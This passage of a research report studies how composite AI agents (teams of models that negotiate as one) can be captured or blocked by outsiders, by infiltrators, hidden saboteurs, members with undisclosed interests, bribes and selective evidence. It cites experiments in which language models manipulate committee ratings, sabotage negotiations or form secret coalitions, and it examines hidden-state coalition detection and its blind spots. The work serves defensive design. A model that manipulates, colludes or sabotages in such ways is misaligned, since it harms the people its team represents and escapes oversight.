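| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The mediator starts with the payment date and then quality, and the buyers ask for the maximum of 1 on both. That gives B 0.7, which is enough, so B drops out. A has 0.3 and needs a price of about 0.71 or less, while C has only 0.1 and needs about 0.56 or less. The mediator adopts C's figure. The seller accepts the quality and the payment date but asks for a price of 0.70. That price would give A 0.51 and B 0.79, which is enough for both, but C would get only 0.37. C votes no, so the team refuses.

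Adopting the most demanding value for each term never hurts a teammate, because all the members want that term to move in the same direction. The method would fail if one member wanted early delivery and another wanted it late. A seller can still divide the team by trading one term against another. For example, an offer with the lowest possible price, the worst quality and the earliest payment would give members A and C 0.7 and 0.9, but member B only 0.3.

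Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues ran simulations in which 100 randomly generated teams of four faced each of 11 opponents four times. They compared the mediated team with a team that lets one representative decide and a team that uses majority or plurality voting. With long deadlines, members of the mediated team got an average utility of about 0.75, and the worst-off member got about 0.5. These figures were about 0.57 and 0.3 under voting, and about 0.45 and 0.11 with a representative.

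Vetoes did better here than in the pizza examples, probably because the team could write its own counter-offers and its members agreed on the direction of every term. But vetoes could still prevent a deal. In another set of simulations, the team failed to reach a deal in 3.1% of negotiations with long deadlines and 8.4% with short ones. When members gave up their say over terms that carried up to 20% of their weight, failures fell to about 0.7% and 1.9%, but average utility in the long negotiations fell from 0.72 to 0.61.

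Members that exaggerated their needs also made failure more likely. With long deadlines, 206 of 4,800 negotiations failed when everyone was truthful. The number of failures rose to 287 when all four members asked for 75% more than they needed, but their average utility hardly changed.

### Infiltrators from the seller and from a rival buyer

A seller might try to plant its own agents in a team of buyers. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues describe a team of five in which only two members are real buyers. The real buyers ask for prices of 0.1 and 0.2, and the seller's three agents ask for 0.9, 0.85 and 1. The mediator takes the lowest figure, 0.1, so the seller's agents have no effect on the team's offer. They also can't make the team accept the seller's offers, because a single real buyer can still refuse. Under majority voting, the three agents could accept anything the seller proposed.

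An infiltrator could still pass information to the seller, a risk the paper's analysis of manipulation doesn't cover. Every member knows the team's deadline and sees each partial offer. A seller that learned the deadline and was able to wait might hold out until the members' aspirations had fallen almost to the least they would accept.

A rival buyer instead wants the team to fail to make a deal, because it may then get better terms. One agent on the team is enough to cause this, since it can vote against every offer from the seller and push the team's own offers to values the seller will never accept.

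To measure the damage, the researchers simulated a saboteur that was hard to spot. It made concessions over time like any other member, but the least it would accept was between 0.8 and 1, while the others' minimum was between 0 and 0.25. The researchers also tried letting the team accept the seller's offers with three or two votes out of four. The table shows the team members' average utility in negotiations with long deadlines.

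| Chance that the team contains a saboteur | Four votes needed | Three votes needed | Two votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Unanimity is best if the team is sure it has no saboteur. A straight line between the first two rows suggests that the three-vote rule becomes better once the chance of a saboteur passes about 11%, or about 6% with short deadlines. The lower thresholds applied only to votes on the seller's offers, so the saboteur could still spoil the team's counter-offers.

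An outsider that wins over an existing member should get much the same powers as one that plants an agent. But the agents in these simulations are simple programs that follow fixed formulas, while language models can also persuade each other.

### Language models that split the difference

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether teams of language models make good use of their most knowledgeable member. Four models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The researchers gave one member the reasoning behind the official NASA ranking and measured how far the team's ranking was from NASA's.

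The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 82% larger when the researchers told the team who it was. The difference is well within the margin of error, so identifying the expert wasn't the main difficulty. The other members tended to propose a ranking between the expert's and their own, and teams that made more compromises did worse in two of the three tasks of this kind. Larger teams also did worse relative to their expert.

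Pappu and colleagues also tested teams on 100 problems from each of five standard benchmarks, using models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below an ideal team that gives the right answer whenever any member has it. The largest shortfall was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the team scored 28% and the ideal team would have scored 47.5%. The best single model scored 29%, so discussion lowered the score by only one point compared with using that model alone. The gap between the team and the best model was larger on a mathematics benchmark, where the team scored 63% and the best model scored 73.5%.

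The habit of compromising may help protect a team from sabotage. In a further experiment, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's results got only slightly worse. They suggest that compromise reduces a saboteur's influence just as it reduces an expert's. The evidence is weak because it comes from three runs per condition with two older, cheaper models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

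A composite agent that averages its members' estimates can resist one corrupted member, but it can also miss a problem that only one member has noticed. The cut-price seller's offer, for example, saves $10 on price but raises the expected loss from $10 to $30, so the team should refuse it. Suppose one of four members has read the annex and estimates the loss at $30, while the others estimate $15. The average is $18.75, an increase of $8.75, so the team accepts. If the seller has instead won over one member that puts the loss at zero, and the other three correctly estimate $30, the average is $22.50, an increase of $12.50, so the team refuses.

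### A committee member with a hidden interest

A team member that an outsider has won over may pretend to be impartial. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) set up a committee of five models to rate four candidates. They privately told one member that it had a connection to a particular candidate. The other four were cheaper models with no such connection. All five rated the candidates privately, discussed them for two rounds and then rated them again.

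The researchers put six models in the role of the interested member: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the committee 1,080 times, varying the instructions, the incentives and how much the favoured candidate needed manipulation to win. That need had the largest effect on bias. When the instructions permitted manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its favourite 19.7 points above comparable candidates on a 20-point scale.

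These figures measure the member's bias before the discussion began, so they don't show whether that bias changed anyone else's mind. The researchers built a program to classify what members said about each candidate, but dropped it because it agreed with human labels only 76.9% of the time, below the 85% they had required.

The committee was one of six tasks, and a model's tendency to manipulate in one task poorly predicted its behaviour in another. Across the first five tasks, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, so a firm can't assume that a model that negotiates honestly will also be honest on a committee.

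Incentives seemed to matter more when they changed the model's payoff than when the prompt only restated a goal. In a bargaining task, for example, a penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable almost stopped the five reasoning models from overstating how much they valued a resource. Llama, the only model in the group that doesn't reason at length, hardly changed. The overall result is encouraging for designers who want to penalise members for bad votes, provided the penalty enters the member's score. It also suggests that a supplier's vague promise of future benefits would influence a member less than a contract term that counts towards its score.

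### Knowing who the blocker is

If one member is secretly trying to prevent agreement, the others might learn to work around it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language-model agents that negotiate over a series of projects, one of which secretly tries to make every negotiation fail. Each project has five issues with four options apiece, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Every agent has private scores and a minimum it should accept. Agents take turns proposing a deal, and four of the five have to support it.

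The same agents play 20 games of up to 15 rounds each. Between games, each agent keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, but no transcripts. The study compares three ways of setting these scores. In the first, the model reports good and bad conduct, and a fixed formula turns the counts into a score. In the second, the model rates the agents on a set list of behaviours. In the third, it chooses its own criteria.

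By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents gave the blocker the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments under every method. But identifying the blocker didn't by itself significantly increase the number of agreements. Between 47% and 64.5% of games still ended without a deal, although every game had a deal that all four honest agents should have accepted and could have passed without the blocker.

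The voting rule explains part of the difficulty. The proposer counts as a yes, so a deal needs three yes votes from the other four agents. Suppose each honest agent votes yes half the time, which is close to how often they accepted good offers from agents they trusted. If all four are honest, the deal passes about 31% of the time. If one of them always votes no, the other three must all vote yes, and the chance falls to 12.5%.

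Some agents also wrongly reasoned that because the blocker would vote no, the proposal was heading for "failure regardless of my vote". The blocker's refusal made every honest vote pivotal. This suggests that members that make this mistake could also be bribed for less.

Explicit advice on how to use trust scores in proposals and votes helped at least one model. In games where one of the four honest agents was demanding and the other three were more flexible, Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement 45.5% of the time without trust scores and up to 68.5% with both scores and advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 36.5% to 52.5% at best. When two of the honest agents were demanding, Grok gained at most 12 percentage points and Gemini showed no significant gain.

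To check whether the advice would have worked by itself, the researchers gave agents the same advice with every score fixed at 0.5, and agreement didn't improve significantly. They also gave Grok agents the scores from the earlier games without advice and then added the advice. This raised agreement by 25 points on average in the games with one demanding agent, so Grok already had the information it needed but wasn't using it well.

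Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because DeepSeek V4 Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement about 95% of the time without trust scores. But a high agreement rate can be a bad sign. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning agreed in 99.5% of games, but in about two thirds of them an agent accepted less than its minimum. A veto does little to protect a member that votes for deals it should refuse, so designers may want a simple program to check each vote against the member's score.

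### Can language models devise wedge offers?

To design a wedge offer, an outsider must work out what each member of the team wants and then find terms that exploit the differences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested these two skills separately, though with one buyer and one seller instead of a team. The agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, the researchers gave one side a ranked summary of what the other side wanted.

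By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' written reasoning had correctly identified more than 70% of the preferences checked. But informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones. On a scale where 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal, the seller's average fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%.

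Sellers mostly used what they knew to please the buyer. They gave up their preferred car model or interior without getting a noticeably higher price for it. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and it raised the failure rate among informed agents from 13% to 20%.

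A seller with these habits would probably be poor at devising wedge offers, since it would tend to give each member what it wanted without benefiting from the concessions. Still, the paper's main results come from Qwen3-235B-A22B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and the paper has no results for newer ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which tested two-party supply negotiations, found that more capable models realise more of the available gain and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off. Later models may therefore be better at exploiting what they know.

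An opponent could also split the work, using a language model to estimate the members' preferences and an ordinary program to search for the most profitable offer. The first step is the one current models already seem to do well. The opponent could instead skip the search and mislead one member about the contract, as the cut-price seller does with its annex.

Language models might also manipulate a vote in which they are voters. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a model votes in an election small enough for a program to check every possible ballot. The benchmark measures how often the model finds a dishonest ballot that improves its outcome, and how often it tries to manipulate the vote when no such ballot exists. A version with an outside party could check every possible offer in the same way.

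### Finding factions in hidden states

Designers may want to spot a faction before it affects a vote. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, propose looking at the agents' hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Their method records these states many times and calculates the mutual information between each pair of agents, which is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's.

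The method then looks for the split that cuts the fewest strong connections. Let cut(A, B) be the total mutual information between groups A and B. Let vol(A) be the sum, over the agents in A, of each agent's mutual information with all the others. The method approximately minimises

cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)

Suppose four agents form two pairs, with mutual information of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between any two agents from different pairs. Splitting the agents into those pairs cuts four weak connections totaling 0.4. Each pair has a volume of 2, so the score is 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. Separating one agent from the other three cuts connections totaling 1 and scores about 1.33, so the method chooses the pairs for their lower score. If all the connections were equally strong, no split would be very meaningful.

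Berg and colleagues tested this on 12 small neural networks trained in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The rewards encouraged members of a group, and especially of a pair, to choose the same action. The method identified the groups and tracked changes in membership. It also did not identify a coalition when agents acted alike but their hidden states were not linked.

Their test with a language model is further from a real team. They gave a single pretrained model descriptions of people working in groups and treated positions in the text as stand-ins for agents. The method found the groups the text described. When a description's explicit labels conflicted with how the people interacted, the labels influenced the result more. A secret faction has no label, so the method may miss one in a team whose prompts assign everyone an official role.

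A more basic limitation of using mutual information to detect factions is that it measures dependence, not agreement. Two members that always disagree can have as much mutual information as two that always agree, so the price member and the risk member might react to every offer in opposite ways and still look like a coalition. A designer would need to compare the hidden states with the members' votes or scores. Many firms rent language models through services that don't reveal hidden states, so they could use only the votes and messages.

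### The missing experiment

Research preprints appear to include no experiment in which an outsider makes separate offers to members of the same team of AI agents. Tests of hostile influence usually put the attacker inside the group. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) studies a malicious member that sends messages and states its decisions like any other member, and contrasts it with an external attacker that tampers with prompts, infrastructure or communication. Neither description covers an outsider that only offers better terms to some members.

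In *Colosseum* (2026), the researchers instruct some agents in a cooperative team to form a secret coalition and deceive the rest, so the study does not test whether an outside party could win them over. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes research on how language models form coalitions as "conspicuously absent". Landeo and Spier's study may be the closest existing test of wedge offers, but its buyers were people.

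The missing experiment could use a purchasing team of five language models, each with a private score for a different goal, such as price or delivery. A seller would try to win a contract that harms the team as a whole. In the first condition, the seller would make a single offer to the whole team. In the second, it would make a separate offer to each member, and all the members could see every offer. In the third, only the recipient would see each offer. The seller's budget would be the same in all three, so any difference in results would come from its freedom to treat members differently.

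The set of offers should be small. If the seller can add one of four levels of benefit to each member's score, there are again 1,024 combinations, and a program can find the cheapest one that would pass if every member followed its score. Researchers could then test the team with that offer and with offers a language model devises. If only the program's offer succeeds, the team is vulnerable and the model has failed to find the weakness. If no offer succeeds, the members may be sharing information or ignoring their scores, and reading their messages should help researchers tell which.

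A further condition would separate the effect of payment from that of persuasion by having the seller send each member a different message but offer every member the same terms. If the team accepted as many harmful contracts as before, a rule requiring the same terms for all members would do little good without some control over messages.

About half the contracts should benefit the team, because otherwise a team that refused everything would get a perfect score. The researchers would record capture, rigidity, and what each success cost the seller. They could measure blocking by adding an incumbent that tries to stop the beneficial contracts. About 80 negotiations of each kind per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in capture from 20% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level.

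## The same offers under different internal rules

If the members follow their scores and the outsider knows those scores, we can compare decision rules with arithmetic before running an experiment. Suppose an agent with three members faces two proposals. The harmful proposal costs each member $10 and earns the outsider $12. The useful proposal earns the first two members $6 each and costs the third $2, for a net gain of $10 among the members. The outsider wants the agent to accept the harmful proposal and refuse the useful one.

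The table shows what each result would cost the outsider. The calculations are new to this report, although the capture costs in the first three rows follow from Dal Bó's model of bribery.

| Decision rule | Cost of capture | Cost of blocking | Does the useful proposal pass if nobody interferes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, open votes | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Majority, hidden votes | $20 | $6 | Yes |
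| Unanimity | $30 | Nothing | No |
| Unanimity with internal transfers | $30 | $10 | Yes |
| Equal-weight sum | $30 | $10 | Yes |

With open votes, the outsider can use pivotal bribes, which pay a large sum only for a vote that decides the result. To block the useful proposal, it promises each of the first two members a penny for a no vote, plus $6 if that vote is pivotal. The third member votes no anyway. All three therefore vote no, so no single vote is pivotal and the outsider owes two pennies.

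With hidden votes, the outsider can tie payments only to the final decision. Capture then requires compensating two members at $10 each. Blocking costs slightly more than $6, because the third member already opposes the useful proposal and the outsider has to win over only one of the other two. A common-terms rule that covered rewards for both accepting and refusing would raise the cost to $30 for capture and $18 for blocking, since the outsider would have to pay all three members. But a majority could still accept a proposal that gave two members $1 each and cost the third $20.

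Under unanimity, the outsider has to compensate all three members for the harmful proposal. It doesn't have to do anything to block the useful one, because the third member would lose $2 and vetoes it. If the members can pay each other, the first two can offer the third up to $12 for its consent. Consenting costs the third $2, so it could come out $10 ahead, and the outsider has to offer it more than that to keep objecting. This assumes that the members can make binding deals after they hear the outsider's offers. If they can't, and their votes are open, pivotal bribes for "no" votes again cost only pennies.

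The equal-weight sum gives the same prices more directly. The outsider has to add more than $30 of benefits to the harmful proposal, or more than $10 of benefits to refusing the useful one.

An outsider with $12 to gain would buy the harmful decision only under open majority voting. One with $25 to gain would also buy it under hidden majority voting. In the bottom two rows, the price of each decision equals the members' combined stake, so an outsider who pays it covers their total losses. Unanimity also protects each member separately, whereas the equal-weight sum would let the outsider give one member the whole $30 and leave the other two with losses of $10 each.

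The table leaves out Dal Bó's right for any one member to switch the committee to unanimity because it works like a veto here. The third member would use it to stop the useful proposal. If the switch takes two votes, the third member can't force it alone and the useful proposal passes. Capture then costs $20, and blocking is still almost free, since switching to unanimity can only make a proposal harder to approve. Dal Bó expects some intermediate threshold to work best in practice. He notes that the US Congress can adjust its threshold informally by sending a bill through two committees instead of one.

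### What a weighted sum needs

The case for adding up scores rests partly on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) state it briefly in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. If the group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group follows any preference all its members share, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

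The reasoning is easiest to follow if the group is also indifferent whenever all its members are, so that its score for an option depends only on theirs. The members' scores for a coin toss between the useful proposal and no deal are 3, 3 and −1, half their scores for the proposal. If the group maximises expected utility, its score for the toss must also be half its score for the proposal. The same must hold for every other gamble, and only a weighted sum of the members' scores behaves this way.

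The theorem doesn't provide the weights, so someone has to decide how much one member's losses should count against another's. The designer can't learn this from the members' choices, because doubling all of a member's scores changes none of its choices, even between gambles. In the useful proposal, the third member's loss outweighs the others' gains if the third member's weight is more than six times theirs.

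Unequal weights also help the outsider, who can pay the member with the most weight. Suppose the first member has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1. The harmful proposal then scores −40, but each dollar paid to the first member adds 2, so capture costs $20 instead of $30. The cost of blocking falls from $10 to $8. In this example, equal weights maximize the cost of capture. An agent whose weights shift with the evidence may start with equal weights and lose that protection later.

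The scores also have to be truthful. If members report their own scores, the third member can claim that the useful proposal costs it $13. The total becomes −$1, and the deal fails without the outsider paying anyone. To capture the agent, the outsider can pay one member slightly more than $10 to report a $21 gain from the harmful proposal, which brings the total to +$1. An outsider with $12 to gain can afford this.

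A similar problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two methods for combining the preferences of people who disagree. Neither is strategyproof: a person can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case, one strategic person can make the trained model's performance arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, someone who disagrees with everybody else gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

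A cap on reports would limit the damage. If no member can report a gain or loss above $10, bribing one member isn't enough to pass the harmful proposal, and bribing two costs about $20. The third member also can't block the useful proposal by exaggerating, because 6 + 6 − 10 is still positive. But if every member exaggerates up to the cap, the sum becomes a majority vote, and open reports would then allow pivotal bribes. A more complete solution is to calculate each member's score with a program instead of asking the member for it. This is possible for a member that minimises price, but harder for a language model with only a general instruction to protect the firm.

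Even honest members with the right weights can agree on a bad option. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, but when members hold different beliefs, they can prefer the same option for incompatible reasons. Pivato and Tchouante call this spurious unanimity.

In one example, the state of the world is r, s or t, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One option pays Ann and Bob 100 each in r or t, and nothing in s. A second option pays 100 only in s. Ann privately learns that the state is not t, and Bob privately learns that it is not r. Each now gives the first option a probability of 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, of paying out, so both prefer it. But their two facts together prove that the state is s, where the first option pays nothing.

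One way to rescue Harsanyi's theorem is to follow a shared preference only when the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. That wouldn't help here, because Ann and Bob both put the probability at 0.96.

A seller could presumably do this to a composite agent without paying anyone, by telling each member a different true fact. Vetoes and internal transfers would not protect the agent, because no member would object. Before deciding, the members would have to share what outsiders had told them. A common-terms rule should therefore cover information as well as prices.

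### Holdouts and private information

Internal transfers do as well as the equal-weight sum in the table, and the designer doesn't have to choose weights. But the members need something to transfer, and they have to agree on the amount. A veto gives each of them a reason to refuse a beneficial deal to get a larger share of the gains.

Dal Bó introduces his model with a developer who wants to buy a green area that three neighbours own together. If all three had to agree, each could refuse even a good price until the others gave up part of their money. The same can happen with the useful proposal, where the members have $10 to divide. If each insists on ending up at least $4 ahead, their demands add up to $12 and the deal fails.

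A designer who knows the gains and losses can prevent this by fixing the division in advance. For example, the first two members could cover the third's $2 loss, and all three could split the remaining $10 equally. If only the members know their own figures, the designer faces a limit that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983.

Under their theorem, which came up earlier with John and David's payments, a buyer and a seller who can both walk away can't secure every worthwhile trade without outside money, unless they know in advance that a trade is worthwhile. To apply it here, treat the first two members as a single buyer of the third member's consent. Suppose the buyer's gain and the third member's loss are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $12, and each side knows only its own figure. In a well-known solution to this case, the two sides submit figures at the same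 time:

request = 3 + (2/3) × loss

offer = 1 + (2/3) × gain

They agree on the midpoint if the offer is at least as high as the request, which happens only when the gain exceeds the loss by $3 or more. The agent then refuses about 44% of the proposals that would benefit its members (its rigidity). The refused proposals are the least valuable ones, so the members lose only about 16% of the total gain. No voluntary procedure without outside money can give them a larger total gain on average.

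The useful proposal still passes under these assumptions. The third member asks for $4.33, the other two offer $9, and they settle on $6.67. But the outsider can now block the deal by secretly promising the third member slightly more than $7 if it fails. The third member then bargains as if its loss were above $9 and asks for more than the $9 offered, so the deal fails. The price of blocking falls from $10 to $7 because the other members don't know about the payment and have no reason to raise their offer.

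A trusted mediator that could calculate every member's score would avoid the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit, because the scores would no longer be private. Software members could have this advantage over people, but only if the mediator can inspect what produces their scores.

### One negotiator for a divided agent

In the table, the outsider knows every member's score. A designer could make the scores harder to discover by giving the agent a single negotiator, which presents one position and never reveals who objected.

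Hiding the members' scores from an outsider doesn't change the cost of capture in the example, because all three members lose the same amount and bribing any two works equally well, but it does make blocking harder. Under hidden majority voting, an outsider that knows the scores can stop the useful proposal by paying $6 to either of the first two members. If it knows only that one of the three is already opposed, it has a one in three chance of wasting the money on that member. To be certain of success, it must promise $6 each to two members, which doubles the cost to $12.

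Concealment also makes it harder for an honest supplier to improve an offer. Suppose the agent uses unanimity without transfers, and a supplier would gain $5 from the useful proposal. If the supplier knew that the third member would lose $2, it could add slightly more than $2 to that member's terms and keep almost $3. If it knows only that somebody would lose $2, it has to improve everyone's terms. That would cost about $6, which is more than its $5 gain, so it gives up. The members miss out on a joint gain of about $12, and the supplier on almost $3.

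The supplier could instead improve one member's terms at a time and would succeed by the third offer. An attacker could do the same to find out who objects, so the negotiator conceals little if it answers many small revisions. It may do better to make a counter-offer, such as asking for $2 more protection against late deliveries, without saying which member wants it or how the others would vote. The request reveals something about the agent's priorities, but a well-meaning supplier then knows what to change.

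If the negotiator also makes the decision, an outsider only has to win over one subagent. If that subagent counts only its own $10 loss from the harmful proposal, the outsider can buy its agreement for slightly more than $10 and still profit. In the simulations by Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues, members also did worst when one representative decided for the team. It would be safer for the negotiator to only carry messages while the members decide by a rule that makes their approval hard to buy.

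### An outsider who persuades instead of paying

Giving one member sole control looks much better if the outsider can offer only evidence, not money. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, models a committee that has to enact or block a policy without knowing whether it is good. All the members want good policies and oppose bad ones, but some need more certainty than others. A lobbyist, who wants the policy enacted either way, designs a study at no cost and has to publish the result. Each member can then pay for further research in private, and they all vote at the same time.

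Akkar proves that no simultaneous voting rule does better than putting the most demanding member in sole charge. Under this dictatorship, good policies pass at least as often as under any other such rule, bad policies pass no more often, and the members spend nothing on research.

Suppose the policy has a 0.5 probability of being good, the member in charge needs to be 80% sure, and research is too expensive for her to bother with. The lobbyist's best study either proves that the policy is bad or raises the probability that it is good to exactly 0.8. The favourable result has to occur with probability

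0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

so that the two possible results average out to 0.5. Every good policy passes, along with 25% of bad ones. If the member in charge needs to be only 60% sure, the lobbyist can use a less informative study, and about 67% of bad policies pass.

When research is easier, the lobbyist publishes enough evidence that the member doesn't need to do her own, because she might otherwise find a reason to refuse. Evidence that satisfies the most demanding member is also enough for any other committee. A member who shares power has less reason to do research than one who decides alone, since her vote may not affect the result.

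The theorem depends on the lobbyist being able to design any study. In Akkar's counter-example, the lobbyist has only two to choose from. The first moves the probability to 0.2 or 0.8, and the second to 0 or 0.6. If the member who needs 80% is in charge, 80% of good policies pass and 80% of bad ones fail. If the member who needs 60% is in charge, every good policy passes but only a third of bad ones fail. Neither arrangement is better in both respects.

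Akkar also assumes that when several equilibria are possible, the members play the one the lobbyist likes best. In other equilibria, they might do research because they expect their colleagues to.

In earlier models that Akkar discusses, members can't do their own research, and unanimity is the best of the simple voting thresholds. The reason is similar, in that the lobbyist has to convince the member who is hardest to convince. Unanimity may give a composite agent much of the same protection from selective evidence, without creating one member that an outsider can bribe.

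The model doesn't include payments, and its members don't disagree about which policies are good. In the earlier test, an outsider with $12 to gain could get the harmful proposal through by paying any member who had sole control. With the third member in charge, the useful proposal would also fail. A designer could let the most demanding member decide whether the evidence about an offer is good enough, and use a weighted sum to decide whether the terms are worth accepting. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. An outsider could still block a useful offer by paying the demanding member to reject good evidence.

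### Conflicts inside the members

A member of a composite agent may itself have several parts. For example, the price member could be a team of three models. If the agent uses majority voting at both levels, the extra level makes the agent easier to capture.

Suppose the votes are hidden, and each member's $10 loss from the harmful proposal falls equally on its three parts. The outsider has to win over two parts in each of two members, which takes four payments of $3.33, or about $13.33 in total. If each part is itself split into three in the same way, the outsider makes eight payments of $1.11, or about $8.89 in total, which an outsider with $12 to gain can afford. Each new level reduces the cost by a third. If every level uses unanimity or an equal-weight sum, the cost stays at $30.

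Lee and colleagues prove a related result for logarithmic pooling, the weighted-sum rule in their model of neural networks. If several subagents replace one member, split its weight among themselves and together produce the same probabilities as it did, the whole group's probabilities don't change.

Richard Ngo, who wrote that paper with Lee and Kondor, has also proposed a more general standard for agents made of parts. He calls an agent well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its subagents don't create conflicts within them. In a well-founded company, employees can keep doing their jobs while executives compete for control. Ngo also compares two divided countries. In one, the factions live in separate regions, so they can make peace or separate while each region stays intact. In the other, they live side by side in every town, so a national dispute turns neighbours against each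 other.

Ngo distinguishes well-foundedness from coherence, which is an agent's ability to act consistently although its parts disagree. A dictatorship can be very coherent but poorly founded if it only suppresses disagreement, which then persists inside families and individuals. He suggests that subagents could agree not to exploit certain conflicts inside one another, but he doesn't yet have a precise definition of well-foundedness.

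If the idea applies to wedge offers, an offer that sets the price member against the risk member might also divide the price member's own models over whether to compromise. The outsider could then try to win over some of those models instead of the whole member. But some internal conflict is useful, because the models inside the price member ought to object if an outsider has bribed it.

A designer could test a team built from separate models by first recording how often the models within each member disagree on a fixed set of questions unrelated to the negotiation. The agent would then receive a series of wedge offers and answer the questions again. A second, identical agent would receive the same number of offers that don't divide its members. Suppose internal disagreement rose from 10% to 30% after the wedge offers, but only from 10% to 12% in the comparison. The difference of 18 percentage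 points would measure how far the conflict had spread. The questions should be unrelated to the negotiation so that models objecting to a bribed member's vote don't lower the agent's score.

It is much less clear how to test a single network. One test could use Lee and colleagues' measure of gains from pooling to check whether joining a group harms the parts of any member. They prove that a member can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. They don't present the measure as a test of well-foundedness, so that connection is an inference.

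In the earlier three-outcome example, the price member put probabilities of 0.899 on a standard contract, 0.1 on a stripped-down one and 0.001 on a fully insured one. It gained about 0.13 from pooling with the risk member. Suppose the price member consists of two equally weighted parts, and the first part puts probabilities of 0.3, 0.69 and 0.01 on the same contracts. The second part must put about 0.995 on the standard contract for the two to produce the price member's probabilities. Measured against the whole group's choices, the first part loses about 0.57 from pooling and the second loses about 0.14. If both parts are identical copies of the price member, each gains 0.13.

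The price member behaves the same way in both cases, so researchers can't tell from its outputs which description is right. Lee and colleagues also prove that a distribution like this one can be split into any number of different parts, and they don't claim that the parts correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. Without independent evidence of what the parts are, researchers could make the same network pass or fail by dividing it differently.
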